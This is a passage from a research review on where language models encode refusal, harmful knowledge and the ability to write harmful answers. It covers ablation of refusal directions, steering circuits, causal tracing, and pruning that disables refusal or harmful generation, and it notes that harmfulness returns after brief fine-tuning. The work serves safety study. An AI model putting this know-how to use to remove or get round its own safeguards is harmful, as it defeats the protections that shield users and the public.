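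They then fine-tuned models on either mathematics problems or harmful replies. The same share of both updates lay along the supposed safety directions. Keeping only that part of an update preserved more of the mathematical skill than keeping a random part of the same size, but it also preserved more of the harmful behavior. In another test, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful replies, then removed the part of the update that lay along the safety directions. Mathematical accuracy fell faster than with random removal, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. Training seems to have a strong effect along these directions, whatever its content.

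Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping activations. This is compatible with the probes that separate such prompts with over 95% accuracy, because the overlap score compares the directions along which activations vary most. A single direction can separate two groups perfectly while accounting for very little of that variation. The result is evidence against a large region reserved for harmful prompts, but it doesn't rule out a refusal direction. Similarly, a small set of scattered weights could matter specifically to refusal even if the largest changes from safety training do not.

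### Which components write the refusal direction

Siu and colleagues traced the refusal direction back to the components that write it. They removed the direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP layers before the middle layer where they had measured it, without editing the residual stream directly. They started with all of these components, then dropped the least important from the set one at a time until dropping another would lower attack success by more than five percentage points. To measure attack success, they used Llama Guard 3 to classify replies as harmful or not.

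| Model | Attention layers kept | MLP layers kept | Share of earlier components | Share of full effect | Attack success using only the dropped components |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |

All four sets contain both attention and MLP layers. MLP layers outnumber attention layers in each set, but the largest single contributions came from attention. Which type appears more responsible for refusal therefore depends on whether a researcher counts layers or measures the size of each contribution.

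The selected components supplied only 50% to 63% of the direction. The many components that Siu and colleagues had dropped each contributed a little of the rest. Blocking little more than half of the signal was therefore almost as effective as blocking all of it, as we would expect if refusal requires the signal to pass a threshold.

Removing the direction from only the selected components also did less damage to Phi-4-mini. It lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.0 points, compared with 22.4 points for removing it from every earlier component. But in that comparison, Siu and colleagues also restricted the smaller intervention to about half of the residual stream's dimensions, so the choice of components may not be the only reason for the difference. Because they treated each attention layer as a unit, their percentages don't show how many individual heads matter.

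### Which components read it

Cheng and colleagues steered the model by adding a refusal vector at one layer, then traced the effect forward to the words of the reply. They treated the model as a network of connections, each carrying one component's output to a later component. To estimate a connection's importance, they multiplied the change steering caused in the output it carries by the average gradient at the receiving component's input. This gradient measures how strongly the choice of the next token depends on that input. They made this estimate at every token of the reply where steering changed the model's top choice.

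To test a set of connections $C$, they steered the model but held all other connections at their unsteered values. They scored the result as

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the score of the token that the steered model ranks first minus the score of the token that the unsteered model ranks first. $M$ is the full set of connections, and $\emptyset$ is the empty set. If $m$ is −2 without steering, 8 with full steering and 6.5 with only $C$ steered, then $C$ recovers 8.5 of the 10 units, or 85%.

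Reaching 85% took about 10% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen3-8B. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing by themselves. But 10% of connections can involve far more than 10% of components. In Gemma 2 2B, the search covered 8,790 connections among 88 attention heads and 11 MLP layers, plus the steered input and the final output. The 900 connections that sufficed could involve all of those heads and layers.

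Almost none of the strongest connections led into the query-key parts of attention heads. To check this, Cheng and colleagues blocked the vector's influence on different parts of the model. The middle columns show the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the model did not refuse when the vector pushed it towards compliance. The last column shows the average loss of steering effect across these requests and 100 harmless ones, for which the vector pushed towards refusal.

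| Influence blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 85 | 83 | – |
| On where heads look | 74 | 70 | 70 | 8.83% |
| On what heads copy, direct and indirect | 6 | 25 | 33 | 64.00% |
| On what heads copy, direct only | 20 | 47 | 37 | 47.00% |
| On MLP layers, direct only | 57 | 9 | 50 | 45.17% |

Only the last two rows compare heads and MLP layers fairly, because both exclude effects that reach a component through other components. Their averages are nearly equal, but the individual results differ widely. On harmful requests, blocking the direct effect on heads removed more of the steering effect in Gemma, while blocking the direct effect on MLP layers removed more in Llama. Within Llama, the more important type of component also depended on the direction of steering, since on harmless requests blocking heads removed 86% of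 the effect and blocking MLP layers removed 50%.

The same connections also carried the effects of quite different vectors. Cheng and colleagues trained two more refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama. The cosine similarities of these vectors with each other and with the difference-in-means vector were only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet the connections important for each vector overlapped by about 90% or more, and those found with one vector also worked for the others. Random sets of connections twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. This suggests that the pathway depends on the model rather than on the particular vector, at least for vectors added at the same layer.

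These results all concern steering, which may work differently from natural refusal. No head has to extract a steering signal from the prompt. The small loss of 8.83% therefore shows only that later layers can act on a refusal signal already present throughout the residual stream without changing their attention patterns.

### Refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also refuse harmless questions that they can't answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* found a shared direction in these refusals and safety refusals, which suggests that at least part of the refusal direction isn't about harm. The study used 213 groups of four closely matched prompts. In each group, the model should refuse two prompts, such as requests for the phone numbers of a fictional person and a real private individual, and answer two similar ones.

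The researchers computed one direction for each kind of refusal by subtracting activations on matched answerable prompts. They used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each in its original instruct version and in a version with extra training on both kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest.

A probe trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from answerable prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on knowledge refusals and tested on safety refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. The original instruct models showed the same asymmetry, but they had already gone through ordinary safety training, so the asymmetry may not come from pretraining.

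Both attention heads and MLP layers affected the part of the signal specific to knowledge refusals. Disabling the ten heads that contributed most to it generally weakened it more than disabling random heads did. Zeroing MLP layers one at a time in the last tenth of the network weakened it more on unanswerable questions than on unsafe requests, though this difference was small in Gemma.

The heads most aligned with the shared direction were in the last fifth of the network in Llama and Qwen, but between 12% and 60% of the way through in Gemma. Inserting these heads' outputs into runs on answerable prompts strengthened the shared signal. The study didn't run an equivalent test of MLP layers on the shared direction, so its results don't show which type of component contributes more. All of these ablations measured the signal inside the model rather than the number of refusals.

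### Whether a sparse mixture is still a location

Researchers who try to localize refusal can accept most of this evidence. A set of about ten layers is still a location, even if it includes both attention and MLP layers. Siu and colleagues conclude that refusal is "not diffusely encoded", and Cheng and colleagues call the steering circuits "highly localized". Random sets of connections worked less well than the selected ones, which is evidence against refusal being spread evenly through the network.

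Redundancy is a harder problem for this reply. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) used several methods to choose the weight rows that matter most to refusal, where each row belongs to one neuron. Changing the chosen rows could make a model refuse requests involving hate and crime, while changing random rows in the same layers could not. But different methods succeeded with largely different rows, so each found one of several workable sets.

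Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, found a related redundancy using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features. Some refusal features stayed dormant until the researchers suppressed earlier ones, so an experiment on the intact model would miss these backups.

A researcher who finds a small set of components that controls refusal should therefore also test the components outside it. When Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from only the components left out of their set, it had almost no effect in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-mini, which supports the claim that they had found the main location of refusal in those two models. In Qwen3-4B, the same test still produced harmful answers to about a third of the requests.

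## The case that harmful knowledge is stored in MLP layers

Researchers who study where transformers store knowledge mostly point to MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical model's weights. But nearly all their evidence concerns harmless facts, such as which city a landmark is in.

### Keys, coefficients and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each MLP neuron as a stored pair. In their terms, the neuron's input pattern is a key, its output vector is a value, and its activation is the coefficient that scales the value. In the model they studied, the coefficient is $x \cdot k$, where $x$ is the residual stream and $k$ is the key, or zero if that product is negative. As an example of a lookup, suppose the residual stream has four dimensions. The first two indicate the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower,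 and the last two make "Seattle" and "Paris" more likely. After the model reads "Space Needle", the stream is (2, 0.4, 0, 0), with a little of the Eiffel Tower because both are towers. The layer has two neurons:

| Neuron | Key | Coefficient | Value | Added to the stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) |
| B | (0, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.2 | (0, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 0, 0.6) |

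The stream becomes (2, 0.4, 3, 0.6), which favors "Seattle".

Real neurons are less tidy. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Human readers found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In lower layers the patterns were mostly about wording, such as fragments ending in "substitutes", and in higher layers they were more often about topics, such as television shows. In the top six layers, the word that a neuron's value promoted most matched the word that came next in at most 3.5% of cases, though chance would give only 0.0004%.

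A single input typically activated hundreds of neurons per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's highest-scoring word was not the highest-scoring word for any single neuron. The experiments therefore support the idea that MLP neurons pair patterns with content, but not that each fact has its own neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) supports the claim that people can interpret these pairs, but it does not show that the pairs hold facts.

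### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the components that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, uses to recall a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of patching with three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer. The last run has the same noise, but they restore one activation to its clean value and measure how much of the answer's probability returns:

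$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.25 after the restoration, the indirect effect (IE) is 0.20 out of a possible 0.55.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve information about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

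A follow-up, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), described a similar division between MLP layers and attention. Early MLP layers added many attributes to the representation of the subject, and attention heads then extracted the one needed to complete the prompt. But the weights of these heads often encoded links between subjects and attributes, so attention may store some facts as well as move them.

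Causal tracing changes activations, so it can't show by itself that the weights of those MLP layers store the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore also tried to rewrite facts in the weights. They treated an MLP layer's output matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they computed a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle, found a value $v_*$ that made the model answer "Paris", and solved

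$$\min_{\hat{W}} \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

where $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values already in the memory. The constraint inserts the new fact, and the minimization disturbs the old ones as little as possible. This method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes a single matrix. In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

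### Newer models

Repeat tests on newer models have mostly found that MLP layers play the same early role, but that attention contributes more. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, two of which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In all four, the main early effect came from MLP layers at the last token of the subject, and attention dominated where the answer forms. In two of the four, attention also had a smaller early effect. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both MLP and attention effects at the subject's tokens in every language model it tested.

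The largest comparison, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), traced facts in 17 models and found a less consistent pattern. When the researchers restored activations, early MLP layers stood out in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers stood out in several Qwen models. They then restored the whole residual stream but kept either attention or the MLP at its corrupted value in the layers where that component's effect was most concentrated. The last two columns show how much of the restored effect this removed.

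| Model | Largest early effect when restored | Lost without attention | Lost without MLP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MLP | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | 0% | 84% |

MLP layers were necessary for recall in all four models. In the two Qwen-based models, restoring early attention helped recall, but blocking it barely reduced recall. Choe and colleagues distrust the blocking result because information can take other routes around a blocked attention layer. They prefer a third test, which sets a component's output to zero in five neighboring layers. In that test, early attention mattered in most Qwen models, but as with other zero ablations, some of the loss could be general damage to the model.

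The role of early attention also has a simpler explanation. Names often consist of several tokens, and only attention can combine them at the last one. Without it, the model may be unable to identify the subject of the prompt, wherever it stores the facts. Choe and colleagues suggest that differences in how models split names into tokens may explain the difference between model families, but they haven't settled the question.

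Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, dispute that a fact sits in one particular layer. For 2,000 facts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for the shortest chain of layers that had to process the subject before the model could answer. The chain averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial token embedding, and it often skipped layers. For more than 80% of facts, they found another chain that worked, usually longer and deeper in the network.

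They call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". Their experiments support the part of this criticism about specific layers, but they patched whole layers containing both MLP and attention, so the results don't show which of the two stores the facts. They also don't know whether models ordinarily use the alternative chains.

### Moving newly learned facts between models

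Swapping weights between models tests storage more directly. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented film facts, such as which actors starred together. They then ran the original models with the fine-tuned weights swapped in at chosen token positions. Swapping them in only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while swapping them in everywhere else recovered almost none.

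They found that recall at the last token required final MLP layers with weights trained on the tested facts, but the attention weights could come from a model that had learned the sentence format and not those facts. This supports the view that MLP layers store knowledge, but places part of the recall much later in the network than Meng and colleagues did.

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, did a similar transplant with a model that takes images and text as input. They fine-tuned it on facts about individuals, then copied weights into the version without those facts. Copying MLP weights alone gave about 80% of the improvement from copying both MLP and attention weights, and copying attention weights alone gave 58%. The shares total more than 100%, so the components must partly duplicate each other. MLP layers also have about twice as many weights in a model of this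 type, which could account for some of the difference.

Both studies used facts that the models had just learned in fine-tuning. Most harmful knowledge comes from pretraining, where the same fact may appear in many contexts, so it could be stored differently.

### Finding a fact and editing it

If a fact sits in certain MLP layers, those layers should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They used causal tracing to estimate where each fact was, edited the fact with ROME at different layers, and scored each edit by how far it closed the gap to certainty:

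$$\text{Rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8 scores 0.75.

Edits in layers 4 to 9 worked well even for the many facts that tracing placed in other layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, edits were slightly less successful when tracing found more of the fact there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

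Across all the editing methods and tasks that Hase and colleagues tested, tracing never explained more than 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. ROME left little variation to explain, since its average scores were above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But tracing added similarly little for the other methods, where the choice of layer left far more variation unexplained. The tasks included erasing facts, which is the closest of them to removing dangerous knowledge.

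Hase and colleagues traced and edited only MLP layers, so their results don't settle whether facts are stored in MLP layers or attention. But the results do undermine successful editing as evidence of storage, because if an edit works at almost any layer, ROME's success at a middle layer doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing finds where a model carries information about a fact on its way to the answer, while an edit in another layer can override that information. Hochman and colleagues propose a related explanation, that if several layers must process the subject in turn, an edit can succeed by disrupting any of them, even one that doesn't store the fact.

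In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is the kind of localization used. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the final answer, so it can rank those that extract and format a fact above those that look it up. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to identify an athlete's sport from activations at each layer and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. Edits limited to those layers held up better against rephrased questions and retraining than edits guided by causal tracing. Localization may therefore help with editing if it identifies the step that retrieves the fact. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls localization a useful starting point but "not a self-contained analysis".

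### Toxic neurons after preference training

Even if MLP layers store harmful content, safety training may not remove it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, a small model that often continues certain prompts with abuse. They trained a probe to recognize toxic text and found MLP neurons whose value vectors pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these vectors made insults or swear words more likely. Subtracting one of them from the final residual stream lowered the average toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

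They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic value vectors hardly changed. Small changes elsewhere had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the neurons that use those vectors less. When they made seven of these neurons easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458.

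The last result is the most informative because reactivating the toxic vectors showed that they still worked. Their survival alone isn't surprising, since nearly every weight in the model had barely changed.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, confirmed in four models that value vectors barely change, but disputed that training bypasses them by switching off a few toxic neurons. They found that DPO spreads its effect over much of the network. Setting the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activations reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, compared with 0.241 after full DPO training. To come close to the full effect in that model, they had to change every neuron whose contribution had moved away from toxicity, which was more than half of all MLP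 neurons.

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that unlearning by fine-tuning also leaves value vectors in place and changes how the model accesses them. Toxicity is only a loose model for dangerous knowledge, though. A vector that makes a swear word more likely encodes a preference for certain words, and knowing how to make a weapon takes far more than that.

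### From landmarks to hazardous know-how

Most of this evidence concerns short facts about people, places and works of art. Hazardous know-how also includes procedures, such as which steps to take, in what order, and what to do when one goes wrong. MLP layers may store the individual facts a procedure relies on, but the model also has to select and combine them over many tokens, which requires attention layers. Hase and colleagues warn that other forms of knowledge may behave differently from the simple facts they tested.

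Causal tracing is also hard to apply to a set of instructions. It usually measures the probability of one correct word, such as "Seattle", and instructions have no single correct word. Ko and colleagues scored whole answers by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens, which could work for longer texts. But two correct sets of instructions can differ in almost every word, so a low score for one wouldn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

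No published study seems to trace biological, chemical or cyber knowledge layer by layer through attention and MLPs. The closest work mostly uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes WMDP's biology section as a test of "proxy" knowledge, meaning facts related to biological risk. Models can also guess some of the answers from the options alone.

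*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) suggests that little of a WMDP score reflects stable knowledge. Gemma-2b-it answered 44% of the 1,273 biology questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%, but only 13.5% of its answers stayed correct in all 24 possible orders of the options. The paper then tests whether suppressing features in the residual stream removes this knowledge, but that method can't show whether attention or MLP layers stored it.

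The features found in such work also tend to be broad. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), the features selected for hazardous biology responded to words such as "bacteria" and "infection", and those selected for cybersecurity responded to words such as "encryption" and "data". These words also appear in ordinary textbooks, so the features may detect a subject without encoding how to cause harm with it.

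*Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications* (2025) examined a model fine-tuned on material about nuclear reactors, a technical field outside WMDP, and silenced the neurons that seemed most important to its new expertise. Silencing most of them one at a time had no significant effect, but silencing six together did. The model's specialist knowledge was therefore spread over several neurons, much as Geva and colleagues found for ordinary text. However, this knowledge was recently learned and concerned running reactors safely.

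## The case that producing harmful answers has parameters of its own

If a model stores harmful knowledge alongside everything else it knows, removing it without other damage will be difficult. But the model also has to turn that knowledge into a usable answer, and that step might depend on weights that ordinary tasks don't need. Orgad and colleagues argue that aligned models have such weights, distinct from those for refusing, recognizing harm and recalling facts.

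### Keeping the sign of the score

They started from the weight-times-gradient score that Wei and colleagues used to find refusal weights, but dropped the absolute value:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,W_{ij} \cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}} \mathcal{L}(x)\,\big]$$

This time $D$ is a set of harmful requests with harmful answers. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly the negative of its signed score. Suppose two weights are both 0.5, with gradients of −0.02 and 0.02. Zeroing the first raises the loss by about 0.01, which makes the harmful answer less likely, while zeroing the second lowers the loss by the same amount and makes the answer more likely. The unsigned score ranks the two weights equally, but Orgad and colleagues prune only the first.

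To get the harmful answers, they had a version of each model with refusal disabled respond to 412 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. Like Wei and colleagues, they then excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary replies, which they identified using 412 examples. For the ordinary replies they did ignore the sign, since a weight with a large effect in either direction is worth protecting.

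This left about 0.0005% of a model's weights, or roughly 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. Wei and colleagues' method disables refusal by removing about 2,600 times as many weights.

### How far harmful answers fell

Orgad and colleagues pruned the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B and tested them on new requests under several attacks. The table gives average harmfulness before and after pruning, on the 0-to-1 scale that rewards only specific, compliant answers.

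| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translated requests with a jailbreak instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Some of these reductions may come from refusal. Pruning made the models refuse more often, so a score near zero could mean that a model could no longer write the answer or only that it was refusing to. Blocking refusal separates these possibilities. With their refusal weights removed, the three models scored 0.69, 0.67 and 0.66. When the researchers removed the harmful-generation weights as well, the models scored 0.35, 0.13 and 0.46, even though the researchers also supplied the opening words of a compliant answer. Pruning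 therefore impairs harmful generation itself, but by very different amounts, and the largest model kept most of its ability.

The reductions looked bigger on held-out requests from AdvBench, which had also supplied the pruning examples. There, with refusal blocked in the same way, harmfulness fell by 82%, 95% and 91%, while scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than five percentage points. The two tests may have used different pruning settings, but some of the effect probably depends on how closely the test requests resemble the pruning data.

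The choice of weights mattered. Removing random weights of matching size, in the same numbers from each part of the network, had almost no effect on harmfulness or ordinary ability. Removing the next-ranked weights reduced harmfulness less than removing the top-ranked ones did, especially in the Qwen models.

Orgad and colleagues also repeated the search using examples of only one type of harm, excluding any that also belonged to the type they would test. The weights they found with malware requests also supported hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and the other pairs they tried gave the same result. This is good evidence that different kinds of harmful answers share weights.

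Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow area, such as medicine, can make it give harmful replies to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Pruning weights identified using examples of such advice made emergent misalignment much less common, although the model still learned the bad advice. Pruning the weights for answering harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Models therefore seem to rely on largely different weights when they give bad advice that the user hasn't asked for than when they comply with a harmful request.

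### When the separation appears in training

Pruning generally reduced harmfulness more in aligned models than in base models when the loss of accuracy was kept small. When the opening of a harmful answer was supplied, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B and by 48% in the base model, with at most five points of TriviaQA accuracy lost. The Qwen base models were exceptions, with reductions of over 93%. They already refused 40% or more of the requests before pruning, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining data contained examples of refusals.

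The developers of OLMo-3-7B published checkpoints from successive stages of its training, so Orgad and colleagues could follow the change within one model. The table shows the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered the TriviaQA score by no more than ten points. The intact checkpoints scored between 33% and 45% on TriviaQA. The researchers ran the test in the last column only on checkpoints trained to follow instructions.

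| Checkpoint | Answer's opening supplied | Refusal weights removed as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 47% | – |
| After further pretraining | 55% | – |
| After training on long texts | 78% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 98% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, seems to have taught OLMo to refuse without dedicating many weights to harmful generation. Pruning had little effect after this stage once refusal was removed, but it worked well after direct preference optimization (DPO), even without refusal. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing, which makes sense because that stage included no further refusal training.

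The jump at DPO depends on how much damage one accepts. With a limit of five points instead of ten, the reduction after DPO was 83%. An earlier version of the paper set the limit at 10% of a model's accuracy, which for OLMo is slightly stricter than five points, and the reduction was only 37% after DPO and 29% after supervised fine-tuning. The separation in this model is therefore real, but achieving it lowers the model's score on factual questions by about a tenth. Orgad and colleagues also caution that these stages differ in more than the training method, so DPO itself may not be the cause.

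Separating harmful generation from ordinary ability also depended on model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the researchers could not do it at 1.5 billion parameters, could do it only with a considerable tradeoff at 7 billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion.

### Generation, refusal and recognition

To find out what else the pruned weights support, Orgad and colleagues asked models to judge whether requests were harmful and to explain why.

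| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, intact | Qwen2.5-14B, pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmfulness of answers (0–1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Requests for an explanation refused | 50% | 100% | 1% | 99% |

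The pruned models refused nearly every request to explain a harm, so the researchers had to supply the first words of each reply to get the figures in the first four rows. Those figures show that recognition survived pruning far better than generation did. But recognition was not fully intact, since the pruned Llama called about a third of harmless requests harmful.

Removing the weights for either refusal or harmful generation impaired that behavior but not the other. With the generation weights removed, both models still refused at least 99% of harmful requests. With the refusal weights removed, refusals fell from 85% to between 6% and 11% in Llama and from 100% to between 4% and 19% in Qwen, depending on the method, while the answers became more harmful. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

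One direction of this dissociation is weaker evidence than the result with refusal blocked, described above, because a model that can't write a harmful answer can do little except refuse. Orgad and colleagues also report that the weight sets for the different abilities barely overlap, with Jaccard indices below 0.033. However, they built one of their two refusal sets from the opposite end of the ranking they used to select the generation weights, so those two sets could not have overlapped.

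Refusal was harder to separate from recognition of harm. After Orgad and colleagues applied Wei's method to Qwen2.5-14B, the model classified only 18% of harmful requests as harmful, and some of its explanations were absurd. For example, its objection to a request about pirating software was that "pirate software" was ambiguous. In Llama, they found no way to remove recognition without severely damaging the model. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the residual stream, but both could still depend on the same weights.

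### Whether the knowledge survives

Two of these experiments bear on what happens to harmful knowledge. In the first, Orgad and colleagues applied the same procedure to 1,000 trivia questions to see whether it could isolate factual knowledge. It could not, since the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in step with accuracy on trivia. So the method doesn't find a compact set of weights for every ability, and factual recall appears to share its weights with much else the model does.

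This makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that the pruned weights store dangerous facts. Hazardous chemistry, for example, is a much narrower target than general trivia and might be easier to isolate. The pruned models kept most of their general knowledge, but their TriviaQA scores don't measure whether they retained the information in the answers they could no longer write.

The retraining experiment addresses that more directly. Training on only 30 harmful examples restored much of the harmfulness score, so much of the knowledge must have remained.

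But the score overstates the recovery. When asked to develop a tool for writing fake reviews, a fine-tuned pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description, which scored 0.81. An unpruned model with the same fine-tuning wrote a full specification, which scored 0.95. A second judge rated how useful each reply would be to a malicious user, from 1 to 10. The median for the unpruned models was 9, while more of the pruned models' replies scored 4 or lower. Orgad and colleagues believe the pruned models' replies lack detail because fine-tuning on 30 examples only partly rebuilt the ability to use the knowledge, but pruning may also have removed some of the knowledge. Their tests can't distinguish these explanations. Relearning also occurs after methods designed to remove knowledge.

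The pruned weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, so we can't treat them as a self-contained module. At the usual two bytes per weight, the 40,000 pruned weights in Llama amount to about 80 kilobytes, far too little to store the language, facts and planning that a detailed answer requires. They must work together with weights that also serve harmless tasks.

### Costs to ordinary use

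The pruned models lost about four percentage points on TriviaQA and four or five on a set of reasoning tests. Instruction following is also sensitive to this kind of pruning. In Llama, removing the next-ranked weights damaged instruction following more than removing the top-ranked ones did, and reduced harmfulness less.

The clearest side effect appeared on harmless requests close to subjects that models learn to refuse. On ordinary questions about financial advice, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still refused fewer than 2% of these questions, but the 14B model began to apologize in 73% of its replies and the 32B model in 46%, usually before answering anyway. This suggests that the weights help the model answer questions on subjects where it has learned to be cautious, whether or not the answer would do harm.

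### Where the weights are

The weights for harmful generation are few but scattered across the network. Orgad and colleagues searched for the shortest run of neighboring layers in which pruning had nearly the same effect as pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough in each model, such as layers 11 to 15 of Llama's 32 (counting from zero). For harmful generation, they needed half of Llama's layers, 2 to 17. Pruning the best run of eight layers within that half lowered the score only from 0.67 to 0.61. In the two Qwen models, half the network was not enough.

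Orgad and colleagues scored weights in both attention and MLP layers, but they don't report how many of the selected weights came from each, so their results aren't yet evidence for either component over the other. They have published their code, and they must have had the counts, because their random control matched the number of pruned weights in each part of the network.

A separate pruning study, *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* by Si, Li and colleagues (2026), does name components. They scored weights by their size and by how active their inputs were during unsafe replies compared with safe ones. They report that unsafe behavior in the models they studied is located mainly in the output projection, normally the matrix through which attention writes to the residual stream, and in the second MLP matrix, through which the MLP does the same.

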